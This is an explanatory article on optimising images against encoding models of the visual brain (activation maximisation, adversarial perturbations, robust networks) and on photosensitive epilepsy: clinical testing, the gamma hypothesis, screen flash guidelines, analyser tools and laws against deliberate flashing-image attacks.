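# Optimising images against predictive models of the brain and perception

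## How images are optimised against a model of the brain

Neuroscientists build computer models that predict the response to a picture, such as how fast a neuron will fire or how active a patch of the brain will become. Similar models predict which of two pictures a person will prefer. Researchers usually start with a picture and predict the response, but they can also choose a response and have a computer search for a picture that the model predicts will produce it. Since the late 2010s, laboratories have tested pictures found this way on mice, monkeys and human volunteers. Developers of image generators use a related procedure with human ratings as the score.

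The predicted response is the number a model gives for an image. The measured response is what an electrode or scanner records, or what a person reports. Optimising an image against a model raises the predicted response, but an experiment is needed to find out whether the measured response also rises.

### Neurons, the ventral stream and brain scans

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. To measure this rate in a monkey, experimenters implant fine electrodes in the cortex and count spikes in a short window after a picture appears. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. At three of their recording sites, firing rates for ordinary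 photographs ranged from 54 to 294, 78 to 223 and 27 to 164 spikes per second. Each electrode generally picked up several neurons at once, so researchers refer to "sites" rather than cells.

Those sites lay in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. The stream runs from V1 at the back of the head through V2 and V4 to IT. Neurons further along it cover a larger part of the visual field and respond to more complex things: oriented edges in V1, curved shapes in V4, and faces and other object categories near the end. The single chain is a simplification. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023) describes several routes from the eye that reach the later areas without passing through V1, and most models leave them out.

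Researchers can rarely implant electrodes in the brains of healthy people. One alternative is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity indirectly and with a delay of seconds. It divides the brain into blocks called voxels, which are a millimetre or two across in good datasets, and each voxel averages over a great many neurons.

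For decades experimenters chose their test pictures by hand, guided by a theory of what a neuron might respond to. Responses to broad sets of photographs often contradicted those theories. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes a neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Such a combination is hard to guess, and an animal can't be shown every possible picture, but a computer can run a model on millions of them.

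### Fitting an encoding model

An encoding model takes an image and predicts the response of a neuron, a brain region or a whole brain. Most have two stages. The first is a neural network that engineers have already trained on another job, usually naming the objects in photographs. Given a picture, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, its features, in a series of layers. The second stage is a regression, which finds for each neuron or voxel the weighted sum of features that best matches the recorded responses:

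$$\hat r(x) = w^{\top}\phi(x) + b$$

Here $x$ is the picture as a list of pixel values, $\phi(x)$ the list of features, $w$ the fitted weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat r(x)$ the predicted response. There are often more features than pictures, and an unpenalised fit would then capture noise in the recordings. The standard remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

Networks trained to name objects are useful here at least in part because their layers correspond roughly to stages of the ventral stream. According to a review by Celeghin and colleagues, early layers predict V1 best, middle layers V4 and late layers IT.

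Gaziv and colleagues fitted their model overnight, between two days of recording. On the first day, the monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, twice each, for a tenth of a second at a time, while electrodes recorded from about ten IT sites. The team ran the same photographs through ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and fitted a linear map from the features in one of its late layers to the responses at the sites. They tested the map on 1,000 photographs not used in the fit. For six such models, the average correlation between predicted and measured responses, corrected for recording noise, ranged from 0.65 to 0.79.

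The fMRI version differs mainly in scale. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014) used ridge regression to predict the responses of 25,915 voxels in one person's visual cortex from network features. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) uses the same method with features from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. The features improved a good deal between the two papers. However, most encoding models still predict one fixed response per picture, as *StimFlow* (2026) points out, even though the same picture never evokes exactly the same scan twice.

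Some laboratories train their own network instead of borrowing one. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) trained a small network from scratch on the responses of thousands of neurons in mouse V1 to 5,000 photographs. They then used the model to optimise new images and showed these to the same neurons. A closed loop is a procedure that records responses, uses them to design new images and shows those images to the same subject.

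### Three ways to search

With a fitted model in hand, the task is to find the picture with the largest predicted response:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\ \hat r(x)$$

The name for this is activation maximisation. Often the experimenter wants to keep a particular photograph and alter it only slightly. The search then runs over the change $\delta$, whose size must stay within a limit $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget:

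$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \hat r(x+\delta)$$

The quantity to maximise can be more complex than one neuron's response. Gaziv and colleagues rewarded an increased response at the target site and penalised changes at the other recorded sites.

**Gradient ascent on pixels** is the most direct method. Because a neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, a computer can calculate the gradient, which is how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the predicted response. The program moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the response, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Gaziv and colleagues ran about 5,000 steps. Without further constraints, this tends to produce messy images. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) describe how earlier searches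 of this sort produced "fooling" images, which excite a unit strongly but look nothing like what it learned to detect. Walker and colleagues started from random noise and blurred the image after every step to damp fine-grained noise. They also averaged the gradient over four copies of the network, each trained from a different random start.

**Gradient ascent through an image generator** keeps the pictures plausible by another route. A generator $G$ is a network that turns a short code $y$ into a picture. Nguyen and colleagues left the pixels alone and searched over the code:

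$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\ \bigl(\hat r(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\bigr)$$

The last term discourages extreme codes. The gradient now flows from the predicted response back through the picture to the code, and the search can reach only pictures that the generator can produce. More recent work, which *NEvo* (2026) surveys, uses diffusion models as the generator. The drawback of using a generator is that a recognisable result depends partly on the generator and not only on the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues found that their pictures got worse as the network under study became less like the one they had used to build the generator. They also found no correlation between how strongly a picture drove a unit and how recognisable it was.

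**Evolutionary search** is used when no gradient is available, as with a living neuron, whose firing rate doesn't show which pixels to change. The experimenter starts with random codes, uses a generator to turn them into pictures, shows the pictures to the animal and records the neuron's responses. The codes for the best-scoring pictures are then recombined and given small random changes for the next round. *XDream* (2020) is a method of this kind. It needs no encoding model because the score is a measured response, but every evaluation requires showing the animal a picture. The results also depend on the generator. The one in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) can draw odd mixtures of contours, spots and textures as well as object-like pictures, so the search does not have to end on a nameable object.

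A simpler alternative to optimising images is to run the encoding model over a large collection of photographs and keep those that score highest. This method can only select from existing photographs, which makes it a useful baseline for the optimisation methods.

### Small changes with large effects

The bounded form of the problem has also been studied outside neuroscience. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would make an image classifier give a wrong label they had chosen. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. A change computed this way is called an adversarial perturbation.

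Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples using only arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In the simplest possible model, a unit's response is a sum of pixel values weighted by $w$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of these values. Adding a change $\delta$ to the picture shifts the response by $w^{\top}\delta$. The total length of the change, $L$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

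If the change lines up with the weights, the shift is $\|w\|L$, the largest that length allows. If the change points in a random direction, its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the shift averages zero and has a typical size of $\|w\|L/\sqrt{150{,}528}$. The aligned change therefore has about 388 times the typical effect of a random change of the same length. This is why a faint pattern aligned with the weights can change a picture's label even when heavy random noise does not.

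Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the change. The best change under that limit shifts every value by the full amount allowed, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights follow a bell curve, this has about 310 times the typical effect of shifting every value by the same amount up or down at random. For a deep network, the same method uses the signs of the gradient instead of the weights and takes a single step.

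Deep networks are not linear, so the explanation holds for them only in part. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version usually fall in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The IT model of Gaziv and colleagues also behaved nonlinearly. For a linear unit, one fixed pattern would work on every photograph, but when the team looked for such a pattern, the model predicted essentially no effect, and each photograph needed its own. The figure of 388 is best taken as explaining why small changes can matter at all, since it does not reliably predict how much effect a given change will have.

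### Converting perturbation budgets

Published experiments use two kinds of budget. Some limit the change to each value, on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. Others limit the total length of the change, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If each of the 150,528 values changes by $k$ out of 255, the total length is $388 \times k/255$, or about $1.52k$.

| Change to every value (out of 255) | Total length (0-to-1 scale) | Pixels switched from black to white for the same length |
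|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 16 | 24.3 | 198 |
| 32 | 48.7 | 790 |

The last column shows why the two kinds of budget are not interchangeable. A total length of 3 allows either an invisible shift of the whole picture or a change of three black pixels to white. A per-pixel limit of 2 does not allow the white pixels. The conversion also depends on picture size. Moving every value by 2 in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels gives a length of only 0.43.

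### Transfer and adversarial training

A perturbation computed on one network often affects another. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines this transfer as the ability of an adversarial example made for one model to deceive a different one, often of a different design. The idea also applies to people and animals, with a brain in place of the second network.

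Image changes optimised against one network usually transfer only partly to others. Szegedy and colleagues computed changes to pictures of handwritten digits that made one small network misclassify every picture. A larger network misclassified 6.6% of the same altered pictures, and a simple linear classifier 28.9%. With random noise nearly twice as strong, the larger network made 0% errors and the linear classifier 5%. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the original network, but the part that transferred was well above the effect of noise.

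Engineers who wanted networks without this weakness began to train them on perturbed pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left(\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes within the budget, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ its loss, a measure of how wrong it is. The inner part finds the change to each training picture that increases the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the changed pictures. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner part. It takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, brings the change back within the budget if it has exceeded it.

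The result is an adversarially trained, or robust, network, though its robustness is only partial. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues' best network labelled only 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attack, and 64% when the changes were computed on other networks. The ResNet-50 in Gaziv and colleagues' IT model was robust, and there is some evidence that this helps the model predict responses to pictures unlike those in its training set.

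### Why a predicted optimum can fail in a real brain

On a photograph picked at random, an encoding model may guess too high or too low. A search does not pick at random. Write the predicted response as the true response plus an error:

$$\hat r(x) = r(x) + e(x)$$

A picture with a very large $\hat r$ may have a large $r$, a large $e$ or some of both. The search maximises only $\hat r$, so it increases whichever of $r$ and $e$ is easier to increase.

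The linear unit shows how bad this can get despite a good test score. Suppose the true weights are $w$ and the fitted weights are $w+u$, where $u$ is as long as $w$, at right angles to it, and a fine-grained pattern that photographs hardly contain. The fitted unit then predicts responses to photographs almost perfectly, because $u$ contributes almost nothing. But changing an image in the direction of the fitted weights moves it equally far along $u$ and $w$, so the true response rises by half of what the model predicts. If $u$ is three times as long as $w$, the true response rises by a tenth of what the model predicts.

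*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a picture made by gradient ascent on TRIBE v2, an encoding model of the human brain. The predicted response to it in the face area was about four times the predicted response to a portrait photograph. Only a brain scan could show whether the picture is a superstimulus, one that produces a stronger response than anything of its kind found in nature, or whether the high prediction comes from a flaw in the model.

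There is direct evidence that models predict neural responses less accurately for optimised images. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, fitted encoding models to V4 recordings from three macaques that had seen objects on natural backgrounds and abstract patterns made by an optimiser. With ResNet-50 features, the model predicted 85% of sites well (a correlation above 0.6) on the natural set and 38% on the optimised one. Optimised patterns can still all shift responses in the intended direction, even if the model ranks them badly, and in the first experiments on neurons, in 2019, such images did drive cells beyond their natural range.

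Ren and Bashivan also found that models scoring within two percentage points of each other for the same site could make widely different predictions for individual pictures. Accuracy on photographs is therefore a weak guide to choosing a model to optimise images against. Most of the robust versions of ResNet-50 did better on the optimised patterns than the ordinary version, and intermediate strengths of adversarial training gave the best results.

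Human fMRI shows a similar decline. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2026) took models fitted to eight people's responses to natural scenes and tested them on 284 artificial pictures, such as gratings, coloured noise and single words. Predictions were worse throughout the visual areas. They also tended to be worse for the kinds of picture whose responses differed more from those in the training data, though the correlation was modest (−0.36). No optimiser had made these pictures, so predictions can worsen on unfamiliar images even when nobody has searched for the model's errors.

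Gaziv and colleagues used a simulation to test how much of the failure comes from the regression alone. They replaced the monkey with units from their own network, so the features were exactly right and only the weights had to be estimated. Even with as many training pictures as ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs, the ratio of intended to unintended effect was five times lower than predicted. The model also predicted larger effects than were measured in the real monkeys, and Gaziv and colleagues suggest two further possible causes there. Each animal's visual system may have quirks that no shared network captures, and the network may be the wrong model of the ventral stream.

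## Photosensitive seizures and the screen limits that followed (1997 onwards)

An encoding model can overestimate how strongly an image will affect a brain. With photosensitive epilepsy, doctors can observe the effect directly, because flashing light or certain patterns can trigger seizures in patients. Discovering this did not require a predictive model, and the limits that now protect viewers come mostly from clinical experiments, many of them done before flat screens existed.

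### The 1997 broadcast

In December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in prime time. For a few seconds, large areas of the screen alternated between red and blue about 12 times a second. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) reports that 685 children went to hospital. More people sought medical help later that evening, after news programmes repeated the clip. According to the official inquiry, more than a tenth of the audience reported symptoms such as headaches and dizziness.

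Most of those who had a seizure could not have known they were at risk. A later clinical paper, *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, reports that 76% had never had one before. Advice to people with a diagnosis would have missed them, which is a strong argument for making the broadcast itself safe.

The sequence was also not especially bright. The red and blue differed by only 25 candelas per square metre (cd/m²), the unit of screen brightness, while most guidelines assume that white measures 200. Colour seems to have compensated for the low brightness contrast. Deep red light stimulates one of the eye's three types of colour receptor without the inhibition that the other two would add. Researchers later examined the televisions of 13 photosensitive children and found that the sets of those who had seizures during the episode emitted more deep red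 light than the others. The sample is small, but the finding fits what doctors know about red flicker. Those sets used cathode-ray tubes, and today's screens emit less deep red light.

Britain already had limits by 1997. In 1993 an advertisement for Pot Noodle, an instant snack, caused seizures in at least three people, and the broadcasting regulator responded with the first guidelines. After 1997, such guidelines also listed red flashes as a hazard.

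### Who is susceptible, and how doctors test

The usual estimate is that 1 in 4,000 people have photosensitive epilepsy. In *Visually sensitive seizures*, a 2022 review for the US Epilepsy Foundation, Fisher, Acharya and colleagues warn that the true figure may be higher because of how studies select their patients. About 5% of people with epilepsy are photosensitive.

Photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25, begins at 14 on average, and is 1.5 to 2 times as common in females as in males. In one long-term study, 70% of patients were still photosensitive at follow-up, although many people assume that children grow out of it. It runs in families, and geneticists have found several candidate genes but no single cause.

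Doctors test for photosensitivity with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A lamp flashes white light at different rates while staff watch the recording. Timar, Deplazes and colleagues (2024) describe the routine at the Swiss Epilepsy Center in *Functional network dynamics in photosensitive epilepsy depend on stimulation frequency*. The patient lies in a darkened room for about 20 minutes, with eyes open for part of the test and closed for the rest, while the lamp runs at rates between 1 and 60 flashes a second. Staff stop the lamp as soon as an abnormal response appears or the patient asks them to.

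In a healthy brain, activity in the visual cortex follows the rhythm of a flashing lamp. The EEG of a photosensitive person can show spikes and slow waves that repeat three or four times a second. Neurologists call this the photoparoxysmal response and grade it by how far it spreads, from the back of the head alone to the whole brain.

The response is a warning sign but does not establish that a person has epilepsy. Between 0.3% and 8% of the general population would show it, depending on the estimate, far more than the 1 in 4,000 who have photosensitive epilepsy. Epilepsy Action Australia's *Photosensitive Epilepsy* (2026), a fact sheet for patients, says that some people with the abnormal response never have a seizure from anything they see in daily life.

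The test is also used in drug development. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher (2025), in *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof-of-principle trials*, explain that careful staff can evoke the response repeatedly without causing a convulsion. The staff can therefore find the slowest and fastest flashes that evoke it, give the patient a drug, and see whether the range narrows. In a British study of the drug valproate, the response weakened or disappeared in 39 of 50 patients.

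### What happens in the brain

Flashing light can trigger a seizure only if it activates a large enough group of neurons in the visual cortex and those neurons fire in rhythm with one another. A flash that fills more of the visual field activates more of the cortex, because neighbouring parts of the field project to neighbouring parts of the cortex. Regular flashing makes the neurons fire in rhythm. Bold stripes can have the same effect without flashing.

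In a healthy visual cortex, a mechanism called contrast gain control makes the response grow more and more slowly as contrast rises. There is evidence that this control works poorly in photosensitive people, so that a high-contrast pattern produces a much stronger response than it should.

Specialists disagree about how much of the problem this explains. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Löscher call the mechanisms "largely unknown", while an editorial by Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri (2026), in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society*, describes the physiology as fairly well understood. Both can be right, because doctors know a good deal about which images are risky but much less about why the same image can be risky for one child and harmless for another.

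Researchers disagree over whether photosensitivity comes from an overexcitable visual cortex or from the cortex's connections to the rest of the brain. Timar and colleagues compared the EEGs of 45 photosensitive patients with those of 19 people with other epilepsies and 20 healthy people. The response to a single flash was no larger in the photosensitive patients, and the response to steady flicker was larger only in the group with the most widespread abnormal activity. But in the photosensitive patients, activity at the front of the head was more tightly coupled, both within that region and with regions further back. The team concluded that photosensitive epilepsy is a network effect, accompanied by an overexcitable visual cortex.

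That conclusion needs some caution, because earlier studies had found larger responses to single flashes, and a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of 11 to 20 patients. The groups also differed in sex, with 41 females among the 45 photosensitive patients and 3 among the 20 healthy people. Some baboons are naturally photosensitive, and surgeons could abolish their abnormal discharges by removing the occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex, so this region is clearly involved in at least one other species. A reasonable reading is that the discharge starts in the visual cortex and that connections elsewhere determine how far it spreads.

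### The gamma hypothesis

Some people have seizures from still pictures, so flicker can't be the whole explanation. Fisher and colleagues trace the first report to 1953, when doctors described a boy who had seizures while gazing at striped curtains or at his father's tie. Most still pictures carry little or no risk, so a theory has to explain what makes the others dangerous.

Hermes, Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité and Winawer (2017) proposed an explanation for why some patterns provoke seizures, based on gamma oscillations, which are rhythmic activity in the visual cortex at roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second. They compared published recordings from healthy visual cortex with the list of patterns known to provoke seizures, and found that strong gamma oscillations matched the list best. The total firing of groups of neurons, fMRI responses and a general rise in electrical activity across all frequencies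 matched it less well. *Induced visual illusions and gamma oscillations* had already found that the stripes producing the most gamma activity also produced the most illusions and discomfort.

In Medical News Today's account of the work, the team describes ways to make a pattern less risky, such as shrinking it, lowering its contrast, crossing it with a second set of stripes or adding visual noise. According to the hypothesis, these changes help because they weaken gamma oscillations.

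This evidence is about kinds of image. The team did not record gamma oscillations and seizures in the same people, and the same images could cause both without one leading to the other. Other work connects them more closely. The book chapter *Gamma Oscillations and Photosensitive Epilepsy* describes recordings from patients in which gamma activity rose before the abnormal response to flicker. *The gamma response to colour hue in humans* reports that the colours evoking strong gamma responses resemble those that are risky when they flicker, with red again standing out. However, the flicker in the patient studies was much faster than the changes used to measure gamma, so the comparison is loose.

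*Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* points out that gamma oscillations might be a step towards a seizure or part of the brain's attempt to prevent one. Gamma would be strongest for risky patterns in either case, so that pattern of results doesn't show that gamma helps cause seizures. In most people, gamma activity weakens when a bold moving pattern speeds up, and *Visual gamma oscillations predict sensory sensitivity in females* suggests that this weakening may protect the cortex. One patient with epilepsy did not show the weakening, which fits the idea but is a single case.

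The direction of cause matters less for screening pictures than for medicine. Gamma could be a useful warning sign even if it does no harm itself. It would be useless only if it did not match seizure risk in images for which nobody had yet compared the two.

### A model that predicts gamma from an image

Applying the hypothesis to a new picture requires knowing how much gamma activity the picture would evoke. Hermes, Petridou and colleagues (2019) built an encoding model for this in *An image-computable model for the stimulus selectivity of gamma oscillations*. The model has no trained neural network and only a handful of parameters, so every step can be inspected.

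The model first measures how much contrast the picture contains at each of eight orientations, from horizontal round through vertical. It adds up each orientation's contrast over the patch of the visual field to which the recorded piece of cortex responds. This gives eight numbers, $x_1$ to $x_8$. The predicted response depends on how unequal they are:

$$\hat r = g\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}(x_k-\bar x)^2\right)^{n}$$

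Here $\bar x$ is the average of the eight numbers, $g$ a scaling factor and $n$ an exponent. The best fit to the data had $n=0.5$, which makes the prediction $g$ times the standard deviation of the eight numbers. The prediction is $0.33g$ if one orientation has a value of 1 and the others 0, but only $0.05g$ if the values alternate between 0.4 and 0.5, even though the second picture has more total contrast. Halving the contrast of any picture halves the prediction.

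The recordings came from three patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain to monitor their epilepsy. The patients looked at 86 greyscale pictures, including stripes, crossed stripes, curves and noise, for half a second each, while 15 electrodes recorded from the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3. The team fitted the model to all but one picture and predicted the response to the one left out, repeating this for every picture. On average, the model explained 75% of the variation in gamma responses, compared with 62% for an older model designed for fMRI.

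The order reversed for the general rise in electrical activity, which behaves much like an fMRI signal. The older model explained 80% and the gamma model 24%. Curved patterns that barely changed the gamma signal produced large fMRI responses. This matters for the methods described earlier because most encoding models of human vision predict fMRI signals. If the gamma hypothesis is right, such a model could predict a strong response in the visual cortex to a picture that poses no seizure risk, and an unremarkable response to one that does.

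The 2019 model predicted weak gamma responses to most of a large set of natural photographs, but the patients never saw those photographs. Nicolas Brunet and Pascal Fries, who tested models on pictures of objects and scenes, had come to the opposite conclusion. The model also does not account for colour. A later study, *Gamma Responses to Colored Natural Stimuli Can Be Predicted*, used a different simple formula to predict responses to coloured photographs, with what it calls reasonably high accuracy. Neither model covers flicker, and neither team tested whether its predictions matched seizures or photoparoxysmal responses.

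### Visual discomfort

Far more people find striped or flickering images unpleasant than have seizures from them. Hibbard, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*, argue that the discomfort and the seizures have a common cause. The patterns that raise the risk of seizures also cause headaches, illusions of movement and discomfort in people without epilepsy.

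Their explanation starts from the statistics of natural scenes. In a photograph of a forest or a coastline, broad features have high contrast and fine ones have low contrast, with contrast roughly halving each time the detail becomes twice as fine. The visual system has adapted to images like this and can represent them with few active neurons. A striped wall or a page of dense text has too much contrast at one scale, which on this account causes a large and wasteful response. How far a picture departs from this natural pattern predicts nearly half the variation in how uncomfortable people find it, for photographs and paintings as well as random noise.

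Half is a lot for one simple measurement to explain, and an image's meaning accounts for some of the rest. Some people feel disgust at clusters of holes, particularly on skin, and the disgust fades if a program scrambles the arrangement while keeping the same contrast at every scale.

Sumner, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory sensitivity and visual discomfort are not associated with altered gamma oscillations*, found no link between discomfort and gamma. People who suffer more should have unusual gamma oscillations if overexcitation causes discomfort and gamma reflects the balance of excitation and inhibition. The first study used sensors that detect the brain's magnetic field to measure gamma responses to moving stripes in 166 healthy volunteers. Neither the strength nor the frequency of the response correlated with how sensitive people said they were, or with how uncomfortable they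 found a set of images (every correlation was below 0.1). This study was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. A second study found no difference between 22 people who found stripes very uncomfortable and 27 who did not, but it could have detected only a large effect.

Some of the same scientists, including Petroc Sumner, also co-wrote the review by Hibbard and colleagues four months later, so the field has not divided into opposing groups over this. The null result concerns differences between people, while the 2017 seizure hypothesis is about differences between images. Stripes could evoke both more gamma and more discomfort than other pictures even if people with stronger gamma responses don't feel more discomfort. The volunteers were also healthy. The result does make it unlikely, if not impossible, that someone's gamma response could serve as a simple measure of how much an image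 will bother them.

### The limits now in force

Five major guidelines now cover flashing images. Three are the most relevant to viewers in Europe and North America. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which US and EU accessibility rules apply to software and documents that governments buy or produce. ITU-R BT.1702 is a recommendation for television from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Ofcom, the UK regulator, has its own guidance, which its broadcasting code requires broadcasters to follow unless they have a good editorial reason not to and give a spoken warning first. The other two are ISO 9241-391, an international display standard, and Japan's broadcasting guidelines.

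The screen limits all define a flash as a pair of opposite changes, such as from dark to light and back. They class a sequence as potentially hazardous only if the changes are large enough, cover enough of the screen and repeat often enough.

| | WCAG 2.2 | ITU-R BT.1702 | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in brightness that counts | 10% of maximum or more, if the darker state is below 80% | 20 cd/m² or more, if the darker state is below 160 cd/m² | Same as ITU |
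| Flashes allowed | 3 in any second | 3 in any second, or more widely spaced flashes | Same as ITU |
| Area allowed | A quarter of any 10-degree field of view | A quarter of the screen | A quarter of the screen |
| Red flashes | Gives numerical thresholds | Warns of the risk | Warns of the risk |

The brightness thresholds in the first row are the same rule in different units, since 10% of an assumed white of 200 cd/m² is 20 cd/m². For high-dynamic-range video, which can be far brighter, the ITU switches to relative contrast once the darker state passes 160 cd/m². A change then counts if the difference between the two states, divided by their sum, is at least 1/17. A step from 160 to 180 cd/m² gives 20/340, or 1/17, so both rules set the same threshold at the switch.

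WCAG defines a colour as saturated red if its linear red value is at least 80% of the sum of its linear red, green and blue values. A red flash also requires a large enough shift in colour. In 2023 the working group relaxed the threshold for that shift to match the ISO standard, partly on the advice of Jordan and Vanderheiden, who admit that little experimental evidence supports any particular number.

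Static patterns get less attention than flashes. Ofcom's guidance covers them, but the WCAG thresholds apply only to flashing, so the browser tool PhotosensitivityPal uses pattern rules taken from expert recommendations published in 2005.

No threshold is safe for everyone. A team led by the neurophysiologist Colin Binnie estimated the risk that remains under each of the older British limits for people who would respond to the most provocative flicker filling a 60-inch television. About 39% of them would still respond if only the area limit applied, and 7% if only the brightness limit applied. Clinical data suggest that about 3% would still respond if the flashes were slowed to three a second. Multiplying the three proportions gives 0.08%, close to the 0.1% that the team published for material that meets every limit.

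That multiplication assumes the three kinds of sensitivity are unrelated, but they may well be related. If people who respond to unusually dim flashes are also more likely to respond to small or slow ones, the true figure would be higher. Experimenters mostly varied one property at a time and kept the others at strong values, so nobody has the data to settle the question.

The limits seem to have helped where regulators enforce them. Japan and the UK both saw fewer complaints and cases from television. Jordan and Vanderheiden found 30 broadcasts that Ofcom had judged to exceed its guidance between 2005 and 2021. Viewers had submitted 80% of the complaints that started those cases, so someone had usually seen the material before the regulator acted. One well-known failure, a 2007 promotional film for the London Olympics, drew 30 complaints of seizures or related problems.

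### How an analyser checks footage

Checking one minute of suspect video by eye, frame by frame, could take a person 30 to 60 minutes. The Harding Flash and Pattern Analyzer, a commercial program that broadcasters and game companies use, has automated this check since 2001. The University of Maryland offers a free tool for web content, PEAT, built on an earlier version of the same engine.

A typical analyser converts the pixel values in each frame to brightness on an assumed screen. It tracks the brightness of each part of the picture over time and notes every rise or fall that reaches the threshold. It then adds up the area that changes in the same direction at the same time. If that area is large enough, the analyser records a transition, and two opposite transitions make a flash. Finally, it slides a one-second window along the video and flags any second with more than three flashes. It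 counts saturated red flashes separately in the same way.

Suppose a film contains a thunderstorm in which lightning lights up 60% of the screen five times in one second. Each time, the sky goes from 40 to 100 cd/m² and back. The scene fails because each flash changes the luminance by more than 20 cd/m², the dark sky is below 160 cd/m², the flashes cover more than a quarter of the screen, and there are more than three in one second.

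An editor could dim the lightning so that the sky brightens only to 58 cd/m². Each change would then be 18 cd/m², and the analyser would no longer count it as a flash. In an ordinary image file, where values are not proportional to brightness, this means lowering the bright grey from about 188 to 147 on the 0-to-255 scale. Or the editor could keep the lightning at full brightness and spread the five flashes evenly over two and a half seconds. No second would then contain more than three flashes, so the scene would also pass.

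The slower version of the lightning is safer than the dimmed one. The analyser assumes a white of 200 cd/m², so on a phone turned up to 500 cd/m², the dimmed lightning would change by 45 cd/m² instead of 18. The flash rate is the same on any screen. Binnie's estimates also suggest that the limit on flash rate protects more people than the limits on brightness or area. A storm lasting more than five seconds might still be a problem after passing the analyser's test. Three of the guidelines include this warning but don't give lower limits for long sequences.

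Different programs can classify the same clip differently. No guideline specifies how quickly a change in brightness must happen to count as part of a flash. This omission matters more now that games run at 120 frames a second than it did when television ran at 25 or 30. Jordan and Vanderheiden propose counting any change completed within 66 milliseconds, and treating areas that change within 20 milliseconds of each other as one flash. They describe both figures as working values, since nobody has tested them on photosensitive people.

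### Deliberate attacks and the law

Guidelines for broadcasters assume that publishers want their material to be safe. In 2008, people posted flashing animations to forums run by the US Epilepsy Foundation, in what some have called one of the first physical attacks carried out over the internet. The journalist Kurt Eichenwald had a seizure after opening a Twitter message containing a flashing image and threatening text. In 2019, attackers used the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter handle and hashtags to reach people who followed them, and in 2020 a coordinated campaign targeted the Epilepsy Society in Britain.

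Quick reactions offer limited protection, because people need at least 160 milliseconds to respond to something they see, and a video at 60 frames a second shows nine frames in that time. Epilepsy Action Australia advises covering one eye with a hand and moving away. Closing both eyes without covering them may increase the risk, because enough light still passes through the eyelids.

Software can limit exposure to flashing images before the viewer has to react. Apple added a setting in 2023 that dims flashing lights in video on its phones, computers and televisions. Zoom introduced a similar function for shared screens in 2022. TikTok screens uploads automatically and lets users skip the clips it flags, and other platforms let people turn off autoplay. Turning off autoplay is crude, but it works even against images that detectors miss.

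The UK made such attacks a specific crime in section 183 of the Online Safety Act 2023, known as Zach's Law. The offence is to send or post flashing images with the intent to harm a person with epilepsy. The intent requirement separates it from the broadcasting rules, which also apply to careless broadcasters, and from the more general laws on manipulative AI. Someone who posts a hazardous clip without thinking about epilepsy may cause the same harm without committing this offence.

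### What the limits miss

**Social video** is the largest gap. In an editorial, Gómez-Galán and colleagues write that short videos, virtual reality headsets and illuminated building fronts produce stimuli that broadcasting codes did not foresee. A television channel can have every programme checked before broadcast, but a social platform receives its material from the public and must decide for itself how much of it to check. They add that there are still no good long-term data on whether children's screen use changes their risk of seizures. They also warn that telling a photosensitive child to avoid screens shifts the burden from whoever created the hazard to the child.

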